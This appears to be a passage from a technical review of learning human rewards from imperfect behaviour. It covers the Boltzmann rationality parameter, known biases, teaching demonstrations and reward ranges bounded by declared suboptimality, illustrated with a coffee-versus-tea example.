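In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues give a general argument for the same asymmetry. They prove that when someone makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also argue that a higher β makes the observer more confident, so it considers fewer rewards plausible.

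The argument that a low β is safe relies on the claim that if a person never makes mistakes, her true reward maximises the likelihood at any β. This claim is too strong, because its proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose the observer thinks she likes coffee either 1 or 2 units more than tea. If she always chooses coffee, the likelihood is higher for 2 at any positive β, even if the truth is 1, though the observer still ranks the two drinks correctly.

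In the simulations, people moved through coloured grids, and the observer had to infer which of 1,000 possible rewards they were pursuing. The observer first estimated β from 20 responses to tasks with known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more responses. When people were very noisy, estimating β led to much lower regret than assuming β = 1, and did about as well as knowing the true β.

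A fitted β also helped with some systematic biases. It reduced regret for myopic people, for whom the best β was much the same whatever their reward, and for people who judged an experience by its most intense moment. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because their best β varied with the reward and a value fitted on known tasks didn't carry over. Even when fitting helped, an observer who knew the bias often did much better. With extreme myopia, the noisy-maximiser model fitted the behaviour well, but about equally well for every reward.

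The value of β also affects whether an observer should ask for demonstrations or comparisons. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were careful, but less informative when they were noisy. A very noisy demonstrator could take any of a huge number of paths, most of which reveal little about what she wants. In a comparison, the observer can choose two informative paths for her to compare.

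In the user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The researchers inferred each reward with a β fitted on the other four. The fitted β worked better than β = 1 for demonstrations, and the benefit was particularly large when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. It made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The researchers had made the controls slippery to make demonstrations hard. The study therefore mainly shows that it helps to give clumsy demonstrations less weight. Fitting β also requires telling people what to want, which is much harder outside an experiment.

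### What a known weakness can reveal

A person's errors can reveal her preferences if an observer knows exactly how she errs. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver who wants to merge into a lane of slower cars. If she plans well ahead, she merges between two cars whether or not she cares much about speed. If she plans only a short way ahead and cares a lot about speed, she tries to overtake by going off the road, so an observer who knows she is short-sighted can infer that she cares about speed.

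The researchers simulated this with four possible levels of concern for speed and an observer who always knew how far ahead the driver planned. When she planned seven steps ahead, the observer typically gave her true reward a probability of 25%, the same as guessing. This rose to 44% when she planned five steps ahead and 50% when she planned three.

Noise can reveal how strong a preference is. A perfect maximiser who prefers coffee to tea always takes coffee, whether her preference is slight or strong. With β = 1, the office worker takes coffee 73% of the time if she likes it 1 unit more than tea, 88% if she likes it 2 units more and 95% if she likes it 3 units more. Chan and colleagues use a choice like this to prove that noisy behaviour can identify the reward completely when perfect behaviour reveals nothing about it.

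The proof assumes that the observer knows β and her exact probabilities. In practice, strong preferences would take a very long time to tell apart. She will have tea about 4 or 5 times in 100,000 if she likes coffee 10 units more, and about 2 times if she likes coffee 11 units more.

They also tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments with 64 possible rewards. For every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses, at least one setting of the bias let an observer who knew the bias infer the reward better than from a perfect planner. The comparison favoured the irrational planners because it used the best setting for each. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

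When the observer instead assumed that everyone was a noisy maximiser with β = 10, his conclusions could be worse than if he had ignored the behaviour and kept his prior. For example, the choice made by the walker at the kiosk was no evidence about whether she liked the market, so an observer who mistook it for strong evidence would have done better to stay at even odds. The high β may have made this problem worse in the experiments, since Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β causes overconfidence.

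An imperfect model of the bias often helped. The observer usually did better by assuming the right kind of irrationality, even at the wrong strength. He also did better by assuming that someone planned a few steps ahead when she in fact discounted the future heavily. These results are more optimistic than Skalse and Abate's conclusion, partly because their theorems must hold for every possible reward, while the simulations measured average performance. Each biased person was simulated and had one known bias, whereas real people have several at once.

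### Demonstrations meant to teach

People may behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues addressed this in 2016 with cooperative IRL, a game in which a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows. Her best action may be one that teaches the machine, even if she would have acted differently on her own. Chan and colleagues cite this work for the point that the highest-reward plan isn't always the most informative.

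Suppose the office worker values coffee 1 unit more than tea and normally chooses it 73% of the time. While showing an assistant her preference, she chooses coffee ten times in a row to avoid confusing it. If the assistant assumes she is choosing as she normally does, with β = 1, and believes she values coffee either 1 or 5 units more than tea, it will put the odds at 21 to 1 in favour of 5. It might then make a trip to fetch her coffee, even though she values avoiding the trip at 3 units and coffee over tea at only 1.

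An assistant that expected her to teach would treat the ten coffees as a clear sign that she prefers coffee, but not as evidence of how much. It would learn less if she had been behaving normally, but it wouldn't become overconfident. A model of her can therefore also be wrong about whether she is teaching. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act irrationally when they demonstrate a task, for example by planning only a short way ahead, because this could be more informative. The training would help only if the observer knew about it.

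### A range of rewards from imperfect demonstrators

An observer could also avoid modelling people's mistakes in detail and just set a limit on how costly those mistakes are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect demonstrators with the same objective. (This is a different team from the one that studied road crossing.) For each demonstrator $k$, someone declares a number $\epsilon_k$, the most that her behaviour falls short of the best available. The method then keeps every reward that is consistent with all of these limits:

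$$\mathcal{R} = \big\{\, r : \max_{d}\, r^\top d - r^\top d_k \leq \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k \,\big\}$$

Here $d_k$ records how often demonstrator $k$ takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, and the maximum is over all policies. Rewards are never negative and add up to 1, which fixes the scale.

Suppose the office worker has coffee 80% of the time and tea 20%, and her choices fall short of the best option by at most 0.1 on average. If coffee is better by $x$, having tea loses her $0.2x$ on average, so $x$ is at most 0.5. If tea is better by $x$, having coffee loses her $0.8x$, so $x$ is at most 0.125. A colleague with the same tastes has coffee 95% of the time and falls short by at most 0.02. By the same reasoning, coffee can be better by at most 0.4 and tea by at most about 0.02. Together, the two women's choices imply that coffee is worth between about 0.02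 less and 0.4 more than tea.

The result depends on the declared limits. If the first limit were 0.05 instead of 0.1, coffee's advantage could be at most 0.25, and the method would exclude the truth if the advantage were really 0.4. Very loose limits would exclude nothing, as the impossibility theorem implies. The limits are therefore assumptions about how badly people choose, and the paper acknowledges that they may be unknown in practice. It suggests starting with loose limits and tightening them gradually while checking the results.

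If the limits are correct, adding a demonstrator never excludes the true reward and never widens the range. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator is certain to narrow it if

$$\epsilon' < \frac{\alpha}{|Z|}$$

where α is the share of her behaviour that earlier demonstrators never showed, and $|Z|$ is the number of state-action pairs they did show. The condition is demanding. With a limit of 0.1, it can hold only if the earlier demonstrators showed fewer than ten pairs, though a new demonstrator can also narrow the range without meeting it.

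Two further theorems limit how far the truly best policy can fall short under any of the remaining rewards. The first gives a small limit if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best policy. The second gives one if each badly wrong reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator whose declared limit is nearly exact, even if no demonstrator is close to the best policy. For example, several drivers might each know a different short cut. None of them drives well everywhere, but together they can exclude rewards under which the short cuts would be a bad idea.

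The first test used a grid with 20 hidden portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal. With all 20 demonstrators, the best policy fell short by 0.043 under the reward chosen by the proposed method, compared with 0.550 under the reward from a maximum-entropy method. One weakness of this measure is that a reward that is equal everywhere would score a perfect zero. The second test used a small language model and five demonstrators, each of whom knew how to use one arithmetic tool. With all five demonstrators, the learned scores preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The average over one to five demonstrators was 70%, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method. A score that was equal everywhere would get 50%.

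Both tests had to select one reward from the range, which always includes a reward that rates all policies equally. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy. With a coin toss as the baseline, this would put coffee's advantage over tea at 0.4, the highest value in the range. That value comes from the selection rule, since the women's choices fit 0.1 equally well.

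An assistant may not need to choose one. Bringing coffee instead of tea would leave either woman at most about 0.02 units worse off, while bringing tea instead of coffee could leave her 0.4 units worse off, so coffee is the safer choice. But if fetching coffee required a walk with a penalty of 0.2 units, the range would not show whether coffee was worth the trip, and the assistant would have to ask.
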